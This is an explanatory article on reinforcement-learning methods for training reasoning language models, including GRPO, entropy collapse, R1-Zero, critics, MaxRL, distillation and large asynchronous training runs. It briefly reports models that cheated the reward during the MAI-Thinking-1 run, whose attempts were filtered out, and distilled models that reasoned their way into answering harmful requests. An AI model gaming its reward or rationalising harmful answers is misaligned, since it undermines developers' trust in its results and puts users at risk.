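GRPO relies on averaging to separate useful steps from useless ones. Suppose all eight attempts, two correct and six wrong, begin with the same sentence. Leaving aside the division by length, the pushes on that sentence add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. A step that appears in both correct attempts and only one wrong attempt gets a net push of +2.88. But a useless remark that appears in just one correct attempt gets +1.73, and only further groups, in which the remark also appears in wrong attempts, will cancel that push. Longer rollouts contain more such accidents. *To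 Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale, derives an upper limit on the variance of the gradient estimate that grows in proportion to the number of actions.

### Why variety disappears

Learning from a group requires attempts that differ. Researchers track this with entropy, which for the choice of one token is

$$H = -\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

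where *s* is the text so far and *a* runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. It tends to fall during reinforcement learning, sometimes close to zero, and the model then gives nearly the same response every time. This is entropy collapse. A model that repeats itself produces groups that are all right or all wrong, so learning stalls.

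Language models start out with little variety at most positions, and reinforcement learning reduces it further. In a model that Park and colleagues trained on grade-school mathematics, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions at the start and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. Part of this decline comes from the reward itself. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) summarises earlier work that attributes the decline mainly to tokens that are both likely and advantageous, because training makes them still more likely.

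Clipping contributes too. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its gradient vanishes. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, so the upper limit never affects it. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) says this disproportionately suppresses unlikely tokens. Some of these tokens matter a good deal for reasoning. *DLER* (2025) reports that the tokens clipped at the upper limit are often transition words that begin a new step.

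A common remedy, Clip-Higher, raises only the upper limit. Park and colleagues explain that the lower limit preserves variety by stopping training from pushing a token's probability down any further, while the upper limit reduces variety by stopping unlikely tokens from becoming more likely. In their test with random rewards, which contain nothing to learn, entropy still fell with both limits at 0.2. With genuine rewards and no upper limit, entropy also fell, though less than with both limits, so clipping worsens the collapse but isn't its only cause. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on genuine rewards without the upper limit was about as accurate per attempt on four mathematics benchmarks as one trained with both limits, but it solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (58.5% against 53.5%).

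### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero made this kind of training standard in open research. DeepSeek trained it without SFT, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the use of the tags.

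Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches. The model changed after each batch, so the ratio in the GRPO objective was needed to account for the difference between the model that generated the attempts and the one being updated. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

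Responses grew longer as accuracy rose, although the reward did not include length. Liu and colleagues compared the base model with R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. Correct responses averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206. They suggest that GRPO's length bias may explain part of this growth. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the bias favours short correct answers, and correct answers also grew eightfold. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped.

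R1-Zero's faults follow from what its reward left out. The model mixed Chinese and English, and a correct answer scored the same in any mixture of languages. DeepSeek thinks this mixing may be because the pre-training text was mostly in those two languages. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but made its coding slightly worse. R1-Zero also followed format instructions poorly, passing 47% of the checks on the IF-Eval benchmark, compared with 83% for R1.

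The most disputed finding is about self-correction, which *DeepSeek-R1* presents as a strategy that emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone teaching it. Partway through training, R1-Zero interrupted a solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. Words from a wider list of reflective terms appeared five to seven times as often. That increase is harder to interpret, because responses several times as long would contain more of these words even if the model used them at the same rate.

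Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in some solutions before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) observed the same behaviour in a partly pre-trained version of the open model OLMo-2, and *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found it in a small Qwen base model, though much less often than in a version trained on R1's outputs. It is unsurprising in DeepSeek-V3-Base, because DeepSeek says the model's pre-training text included many mathematical and coding solutions, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing behaviour far more frequent.

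It is less clear how much reflection helps. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of a set of questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the responses with and without reflection. For nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found mid-course changes of approach in about 6% of reasoning traces, usually with lower accuracy. A model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly, so neither result proves that reflection is useless. Liu and colleagues also did not examine whether reflection helps during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

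### A learned critic or a group of attempts?

To assign credit, PPO instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished rollout. If the critic predicts 0.3 before a step and 0.7 after it, the step can get credit for the difference of 0.4 before the final result is known. Using the critic's later predictions in place of the real outcome is called bootstrapping. It reduces noise, but any error in those predictions can bias the gradient. A setting called λ controls how much PPO bootstraps. At λ = 1, PPO uses the real reward and needs the critic only as a baseline.

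DeepSeek did without a critic because the network is usually about as large as the model it assists, and because predicting the final reward from a partial answer is hard when the model may later reverse what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was set to the common default of 0.95, but nearly as well when λ was 1. Most open projects then dropped critics.

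The Scale study, published in November 2026, suggests that the better choice depends on the number of rollouts per update. Wei and colleagues carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models and the rest with small networks on simulated control tasks. They measured two properties of each method's gradient estimate. Its alignment, *c*, describes how closely the estimate would point in the true direction with unlimited data. Its noise scale, ν, describes how much it varies from sample to sample. With *B* rollouts per update, the expected agreement with the true direction is roughly

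$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a critic gives *c* = 0.9 and ν = 100, while a group baseline gives *c* = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 rollouts the critic is far ahead, at 0.56 against 0.25. With 65,536 the group baseline leads by 0.99 to 0.90, because more data removes noise but not the critic's errors. The two cross at about 3,700.

The training runs mostly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 rollouts, but GRPO tied with or beat every version at 1,024 and above. With a 4-billion-parameter model trained on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The critic helped more on longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook the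 PPO version that relied most on its critic rose from 4 when episodes lasted 5 actions to 65,536 when they lasted 200. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) had also found that methods without a critic fell behind PPO on long control tasks.

A critic takes extra computing but can reduce the number of rollouts needed. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the GPU time (91 hours against 342). At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less GPU time. Wei and colleagues gave the critics reference answers or the hidden tests, which may not always be available. The command-line results also come from only one training run per setting, with a small model.

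### Giving hard problems more weight

GRPO and PPO estimate the gradient differently, but both are designed to raise the average reward. For a reward of 1 or 0, that means raising the average success rate *p*, so going from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as going from 50% to 51% on another. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) proposes maximising the average of log *p* instead, which makes going from 1% to 2% count as much as going from 50% to 100%. The negative of log *p* is the cross-entropy loss for producing a correct answer, whatever reasoning the model uses to reach it.

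The gradient of log *p* is the ordinary gradient divided by *p*, which is hard to estimate when successes are rare. The method, MaxRL, uses an expansion in terms of pass@k:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues prove that making *N* attempts and averaging the gradients of only the successful ones gives an unbiased estimate of the first *N* terms. Extra attempts therefore bring the objective closer to log *p*, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise. The table applies their formulas to problems of different difficulty.

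| Method | Weight at 1% success | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL, first 8 terms | 7.7 | 2 | 1 |
| MaxRL, first 128 terms | 72 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact log *p* | 100 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO also gives extra weight to hard problems, because it divides by the standard deviation, but it gives just as much to problems the model has almost mastered. MaxRL changes one line of GRPO's code to divide by the group's mean reward instead. In the example with two correct attempts out of eight, the advantages become +3 for correct attempts and −1 for incorrect ones.

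The published results favour MaxRL, though on small models. In a maze task with a network of 3 million parameters, MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze did better than GRPO with 128. A language model of 360 million parameters, trained repeatedly on the same grade-school problems, at first improved more slowly with MaxRL than with GRPO, but did better with MaxRL after about 30 passes through the data. In the full version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained with MaxRL matched or beat the same models trained with GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, and their answers lost less variety.

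The heavier weighting also has a drawback when the verifier is imperfect. If a model guesses the right answer once in a hundred attempts, MaxRL reinforces that guess far more strongly than ordinary reinforcement learning would. MaxRL also makes no update for a problem when every attempt in the group fails. With eight attempts per group, a problem the model solves 1% of the time still contributes nothing in 92% of groups.

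## Could more or better examples do the same job?

Reinforcement learning amounts to weighted fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, so a developer with good enough examples might not need a reward. The main alternatives differ in who writes the text and what the model learns from it.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the model learns from | Needs a model already trained by reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
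| More demonstrations | People | Every token | No |
| Rejection sampling, STaR | The model itself | The attempts that a verifier accepts | No |
| DAgger | The model itself | An expert's correction at each step | No |
| Distillation | A stronger model | Every token | Usually |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | A teacher's probability for each token | Usually |

### More demonstrations

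More text of the usual kind doesn't fix most of the faults of imitation. Text that spells out the thinking is more useful. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter base model on 20,480 solutions to mathematics problems. The base model scored 14.7% on the 2024 AIME exam. Training on the final write-ups alone raised this to 17.0%, while training on the same write-ups with the full chain of thought raised it to 66.0%. But another model wrote that reasoning, and it would take people a long time to write out their own for thousands of problems.

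The internet does contain some text of this kind, mixed with far more that gives only answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) study this kind of mixture in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using a deliberately simple task. The model sees 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. A quarter of the training examples include the running product after each number, and the rest give only the answer. The running product is easy to learn one step at a time, but learning to give the answer directly is very hard because changing any single number flips the answer.

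Small transformers trained to predict this text reproduced the mixture. About a quarter of the time, they wrote out the steps and answered correctly. The rest of the time they guessed and were right half the time, for a total accuracy of 62.5%. When they always chose the most likely token, they skipped the steps and did no better than chance, even after training on more than ten million examples.

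The switch happens when worked examples make up a third of the data. The first running product is the first number itself, so that number could be the start of a worked solution or a complete short answer. If *p* is the share of worked examples, the model continues after the first number with probability 2*p*/(1+*p*) and stops with probability (1−*p*)/(1+*p*), so continuing is more likely only when *p* is above one third.

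Reinforcement learning raises that share. Worked solutions are always right and guesses are right half the time, so if training keeps only the correct attempts, the odds of a worked solution double in each round:

$$p_{n+1} = \frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

One round raises the share from 25% to 40%, which is enough. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% soon after the switch to reinforcement learning, unless the switch came too early in pre-training. For a simpler, linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the method works efficiently as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare in the length of the input.

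Better examples would have worked here too. When three-quarters of the data showed the steps, the model learned the task quickly from next-token prediction alone. In this setting, reward does the same job as careful data selection but requires only a way to check the model's attempts. The theory also assumes that the rare demonstrations are correct and are for the same task that the reward measures.

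Tests with Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics gave less clear-cut results. When only 5% of the examples included worked solutions, fine-tuning levelled off below the accuracy of a model trained on fully worked data. Reinforcement learning soon matched that model's accuracy. In further runs it exceeded that accuracy, with solutions that looked different from the training examples, which the theory does not explain.

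### Training on the model's own correct attempts

In rejection sampling, the model makes several attempts at each problem, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, repeats this cycle with the improved model. The training text suits the model's abilities because the model wrote it, and it can include attempts in which the model recovered from a mistake.

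Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a model's own correct attempts is hardly an alternative to reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, with no baseline, the policy gradient is the same as the SFT gradient on the correct attempts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this method with GRPO on chemistry questions, using a 3-billion-parameter model. The two methods were similar in what the model learned and how much it forgot.

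Rejection sampling doesn't push the model away from wrong attempts, which can matter for stability. In the product task, STaR became unstable when it sampled at a high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common) and checked only the final answer. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to the lack of negative rewards and to how little information the reward carried. With rejection sampling, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

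### Correction by an expert or a teacher

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and Bagnell developed with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, addresses the model's lack of practice on its own mistakes. The learner acts, an expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections together with the earlier data. If a learner driving a car drifts towards the verge, for example, it gets examples of how to steer back. The records also contain the learner's own uninformed choices, so it has less reason to treat a past choice as evidence that the choice was right. Shenfeld and colleagues note that this kind of training can work better than training on recordings, even when the same expert supplies both the corrections and the recordings.

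In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this argument applies to language models, because a model cannot take back a token it has written. The objection is weaker for models that reason at length, since they can correct a mistake in later tokens. The amount of expert work required is a bigger obstacle. R1-Zero made millions of attempts during training, too many for any group of experts to review step by step.

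A stronger model can take the expert's place, most simply through ordinary distillation, in which the student copies the teacher's solutions. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the student improved beyond mathematics. The student's score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding benchmark and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher gave similar results. Both teachers had learned partly through reinforcement learning.

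Distillation supplies the missing thinking but doesn't let the student practice on its own mistakes. The solutions are also suited to the teacher's abilities rather than the student's. Weaker students trained on the same data as stronger ones gained little or got worse, and they tended to copy the length of the reasoning without getting its benefits. Training on long reasoning also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after they had reasoned that the answer would serve an educational purpose.

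On-policy distillation combines the teacher with the main idea of DAgger. The student writes the attempt, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) gives the most common form, in which token $y_t$ gets the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $s_t$ the task plus the student's text up to that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is +1.1. If the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is −3.0. Unlike GRPO, this method scores every token separately, so the student can learn which step went wrong.

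This method also doesn't train the student to outperform the teacher, because the advantage, averaged over the student's choices, is highest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) describes the teacher as the only reference that determines the direction of the update. An outcome reward doesn't impose this limit, because it favours any successful attempt.

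The scores also depend on how well the teacher can judge text it would never have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers need to check the teacher's reliability on the student's own attempts. According to *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student can drift further from the teacher with each round of training and start producing text that the teacher scores unreliably. The paper proposes generating attempts from a blend of the student and the teacher.

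The same model can be both student and teacher if it sees extra information when acting as the teacher. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes earlier methods that give the teacher information such as the right answer or a verified solution. This removes the need for a teacher already trained by reward, but someone still has to supply or check the answers.

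### Why would the model's own attempts help?

It is puzzling that a model can learn from its own output. In RLHF, for example, the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none. Developers could skip the reward model and train the policy on people's preferences directly. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) does this by raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one.

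Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. They also analyse a method that trains a model to prefer human demonstrations to its own samples. In one version, the average update equals that of SFT, so sampling without a separate score has no effect on average.

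In practice, training a reward model first worked better than applying DPO directly to the preference data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested both methods by training Pythia models to summarise online posts and using GPT-4o to compare the summaries with human ones. Ordinary DPO on a 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of comparisons, and a second pass over the data raised this to 52.2%. The other method was to train a reward model on the same preferences, use it to pick the best and worst of 25 sampled summaries for each post, and apply DPO to those pairs. This won 56.1% from the same starting point and 59.3% when it followed ordinary DPO.

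The proposed explanation is that checking an answer can be simpler than generating one, a difference Swamy and colleagues call a generation-verification gap. Checking a sudoku solution, for example, is much easier than finding one. A neural network needs fewer examples to learn a simple checker than a complicated generator. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well on that checker. Together, these two steps limit the search to policies that are optimal for some simple checker, whereas direct training has to search all policies.

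Two kinds of evidence support this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. The longer route also lost most of its advantage on two tasks where checking should be no simpler than generating. On two-word summaries, its win rate was 23.2%, against 21.9% for ordinary DPO. On the other task, the reward was word overlap with a human summary that neither model could see, and the scores were 0.352 and 0.354.

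The second test is less convincing than the first, because a reward model that cannot see the reference summary may be inaccurate, which would remove the advantage for a different reason. The researchers also say their explanation is the one of six they failed to rule out, and they tested it only on summarisation with small models. There is less to explain when the verifier is an answer key or a suite of software tests, because each score can give the model information that its training text did not contain.

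### Memorising and generalising

In the best-known direct comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT and trained it further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute. One task was to combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24, with every jack, queen and king counting as 10. The other was to follow directions through city streets using compass points. The tests then changed the rules or the images.

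| Change in the test | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| "Left" and "right" replace compass points (share of steps correct) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Red cards replace black ones (images) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities (images) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The two methods differed in more than their training objective. During reinforcement learning, the model could revise its answer after a message from the verifier. On the card task, ten rounds of checking improved accuracy under the new rule by about 6 points, but a single round improved it by only about 0.5. Every reinforcement learning run without SFT failed, and reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rule when it started from a model with too much SFT.

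*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure of SFT and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained on "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none in which numbers or letters stood for the moves. When the researchers gave it the new instructions but scored its answers by the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore instructions that never changed in training.

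Changing the names of the moves from one training example to the next raised success on the new versions to 84–92%. It did not help with harder puzzles, so Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning for those. With both changes, the Qwen model solved 40% of the hardest Sokoban puzzles, compared with 10% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still did better in one case, a Llama model playing with five cards instead of four (37% against 23%).

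Other failures of SFT came from stopping too soon. Ren and colleagues found that after one pass through their mathematics data, the model improved at mathematics but gained little in coding and science, and became worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the base model at all four. Repetition also mattered more than variety when the number of training steps was fixed. The model scored 61.7% on AIME after eight passes through 2,500 examples, compared with 48.0% after one pass through 20,000.

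The amount of data may explain much of the remaining difference. GRPO typically trains on eight attempts per problem, while an SFT dataset often has one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem scored lower than reinforcement learning. SFT with as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, scored nearly as high. Adding some 98,000 wrong attempts brought SFT to the same score as reinforcement learning, perhaps because many of them contain sound intermediate steps.

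The source of the solutions mattered too. The best mixture took 90% from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, and it beat reinforcement learning. On a second base model, the best mixture only tied with reinforcement learning, at 42.6 against 42.5. Some of the differences may reflect the format of the answers rather than the reasoning, because several of the fine-tuned models scored around 1% on MMLU-Pro, far below random guessing on a test with up to ten options per question.

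*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text, and offers another explanation based on the training data: reinforcement learning in effect filters out problems that are too easy or too hard for the model. A similar filter can improve supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The newer experiments refute the claim that SFT can only memorise. They are much weaker evidence that developers can do without reward, because SFT was passing on what other models had learned through reward. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task. Hou and colleagues took most of their best data from a reward-trained copy of the model they were fine-tuning.

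### Forgetting

Training on a new task can also damage a model's existing abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left older abilities almost unchanged. SFT produced the same gains but substantially weakened the older abilities, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

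The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the model's answers on the new task before and after training. An example shows why reinforcement learning changes the model less. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the model gives the first 40% of the time, the second 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other half of the time. Keeping only the correct attempts raises the two answers to 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.69 from the original model. This is the smallest change that removes all the errors. If the model is instead trained on an expert's examples that always use the second answer, it has to go from giving that answer 10% of the time to 100%, and the divergence is 2.30.

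Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small image classifier, where they could calculate the labels that would solve the new task with the least divergence from the original model. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Outside such toy problems, the ideal labels aren't known in advance, but a model trained by reinforcement learning can supply a good approximation. When they fine-tuned a second model on the outputs of one trained this way, it learned the new task as well as the first model did, with no more forgetting.

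## How is a large reinforcement learning run organised?

A GRPO update takes a few lines of arithmetic, but a large run must generate and score millions of attempts and keep the model improving for weeks. Lambert describes reinforcement learning at the frontier as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. Two companies published detailed accounts of such runs in 2026. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on up to 4,864 GPUs (the processors that run neural networks), and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run on about 10,500 GPUs.

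### Learning to reason from scratch

Developers now train most reasoning models on worked chains of thought before reinforcement learning begins. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes a typical case from November 2025. The company Prime Intellect first fine-tuned an open base model on millions of examples, most of them with reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

MAI-Thinking-1 started without any such examples, so Microsoft AI used the template from DeepSeek's R1-Zero to get the first chains of thought. Microsoft AI argues that abilities copied from another model are less robust and harder to steer over a long run, although INTELLECT-3 was also still improving when its training stopped.

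Microsoft then trained three specialist models from the same mid-trained model, so that it could work on them in parallel. It trained one on mathematics, science and competitive programming, another on software engineering and tool use, and the third on being helpful and safe. It used the same version of GRPO for all three, but different tasks and rewards.

The training program tested each problem before generating a full group of attempts, to avoid groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. The current model first made 16 attempts. If between 5% and 80% of them succeeded (from 1 to 12 of the 16), the model made a full group of 128. Training used that group only if between 10% and 80% of its attempts succeeded. Rejecting a problem at the early check took an eighth as many attempts as generating a full group.

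Microsoft's filter removes very hard problems. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing the early check, and almost no chance of then reaching 13 successes in 128. MaxRL would give such problems the most weight. The filter saves compute, but the model cannot learn from a problem until it can solve that problem about 10% of the time.

Long attempts take a lot of compute, and a weak model rarely benefits from them. Microsoft therefore limited attempts to about 8,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit in stages to about 128,000. Until the last stage, the reward also included a length penalty, which grew with the share of the limit that an attempt used and with the problem's pass rate. This taught the model to be brief on easy problems, while it could still make long attempts at hard ones. For example, an attempt that used half the limit lost 0.1 points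 on a problem with an 80% pass rate, but only about 0.01 on a problem with a 10% pass rate.

Reflection AI handled length differently, by attaching a requested level of effort to each of Beam's tasks. That level set a token budget, and an attempt that ran out of tokens got no credit for correctness. Among equally correct attempts, shorter ones scored higher. The finished model therefore adjusts the length of its reasoning to the level of effort a user requests.

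Microsoft adjusted the upper clipping limit during training to keep the specialists' answers varied. The lower limit on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities was 0.4, while the upper limit started at 2.5 and could rise to 5. After each step, the program estimated the model's entropy. If it was below the target of 0.3, the program raised the upper limit by 0.25, which let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. If it was above the target, the program lowered the limit by the same amount. Microsoft found that this worked better than adding a reward for entropy.

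A further change dealt with sudden, very large gradients. GRPO's clipping does not limit the gradient when a token from a wrong attempt has become more likely since the model wrote it, so a token that is now a hundred times as likely has a gradient a hundred times as large. Microsoft capped the ratio of new to old probability at 50 in every case, so tokens above the cap no longer affect the update.

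### Restarting after a collapse

Early versions of the MAI-Thinking-1 run sometimes collapsed. Small numerical differences between the software that generated attempts and the software that trained on them built up until the model's scores suddenly dropped. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the drop often failed, because the parameters had already been damaged many steps earlier.

Microsoft AI instead collected about a million successful attempts from the run, used them to fine-tune the mid-trained model, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. This method, called self-distillation, carries over what the model has learned to do but leaves the damaged parameters behind. Microsoft also used it to move the run onto newer pre-trained models and to filter out attempts that had cheated the reward.

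Attempts from very early in the run made the new model worse, but using only attempts from the final checkpoint also gave weaker results once reinforcement learning resumed. Attempts from a range of strong, late checkpoints worked best, perhaps because they were more varied. Using many more than a million attempts brought little benefit and risked narrowing the model's output so much that it had little room to explore. Attempts with wrong final answers were about as useful as successful ones, which fits the finding by Hou and colleagues that wrong attempts can improve fine-tuning.

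Self-distillation after a collapse became less frequent as Microsoft improved the software and the training method. This safeguard takes a lot of compute, though, because each restart requires another round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can continue.

### Generating and training at the same time

The simplest schedule alternates between two jobs. Inference software uses the newest weights (the model's parameters) to generate a batch of attempts, and then the trainer uses those attempts to update the weights. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLAX*, an account of Apple's training system, that the machines for each job are idle while the other job runs.

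The waste is much greater when attempts vary in length. In Beam's run, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. At that rate, a batch of only 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of including at least one that took over an hour (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). In about one in five of Beam's training steps, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. With an alternating schedule, thousands of GPUs would have spent most of that time waiting.

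Large runs are therefore asynchronous. Most of the GPUs generate attempts continuously, while the rest train the model continuously. A control program sends finished attempts to the training GPUs and new weights back to the generating GPUs.

| Run | GPUs generating attempts | GPUs training | Limit on old attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 (largest job) | 4,096 | 768 | 8 weight updates to the inference machines |
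| Beam (maximum) | 8,576 | 1,920 | A time limit for each kind of task |
| INTELLECT-3 | 352 | 128 | 8 versions of the model |

Beam's twelve main jobs produced more than 80 million attempts. Preparatory runs and the final merging of its specialists brought the total to over 100 million.

Beam's inference machines load new weights after every training step, while many attempts are still unfinished. They continue each attempt from the next token, so one attempt may contain text from several versions of the model. The system records which version generated each token. Senghaas and colleagues used the same method for INTELLECT-3, where a training step took about 25 minutes with these in-flight updates and more than twice as long without them.

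In-flight updates change Beam's weights while it is writing. The inference software stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again, and it recalculates them only when the next turn begins. For the rest of the current turn, the model combines new weights with results from old ones, so the token probabilities may not match those of any single version.

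DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, and machine failures also interrupt jobs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that restarting the interrupted attempts from scratch would teach the model to write less. A six-hour attempt is far more likely to be interrupted than a ten-minute one, so the finished attempts would include too many short ones. To avoid this, DeepSeek saves every token as soon as the model produces it and resumes each attempt from where it stopped.

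Beam's time limits also remove slow attempts, but this is deliberate. Reflection AI set the limits separately for different tasks and kept a group of attempts only if enough of them had finished.

### Learning from old attempts

The model is updated between the time an attempt is generated and the time the trainer uses it. The number of updates in between is the attempt's staleness. Beam's tokens were five versions old on average. Microsoft sent new weights to its inference machines every five gradient steps and discarded attempts more than eight of these updates old, so an attempt could lag by up to 40 gradient steps.

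Staleness matters because the policy gradient is an average over attempts from the current model. The usual correction is an importance weight, which is the ratio in the GRPO objective. The exact weight for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. With 1,000 tokens and a ratio of only 1.01 for each, the product is about 21,000, so a single attempt could dominate the batch. Lambert notes that exact importance weighting breaks down on long responses for this reason. Most methods instead weight each token separately and limit extreme ratios, which makes training more stable but leaves some error in the gradient.

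Staleness tends to be worst on the hardest problems, since they produce the longest attempts. Microsoft slightly lowered the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) to compensate as it raised the length limit for MAI-Thinking-1. In Beam's run, the largest source of staleness was the difference in finishing time between attempts in the same group. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a quick attempt may have to wait for a slow one while the model continues to be updated.

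Generating more attempts at once keeps the trainer supplied, but the attempts are older by the time it uses them. Reflection AI increased the number in progress when the trainer was waiting and reduced it when attempts accumulated or grew too old. The best number changed with the mixture of tasks, so the team had to keep adjusting it.

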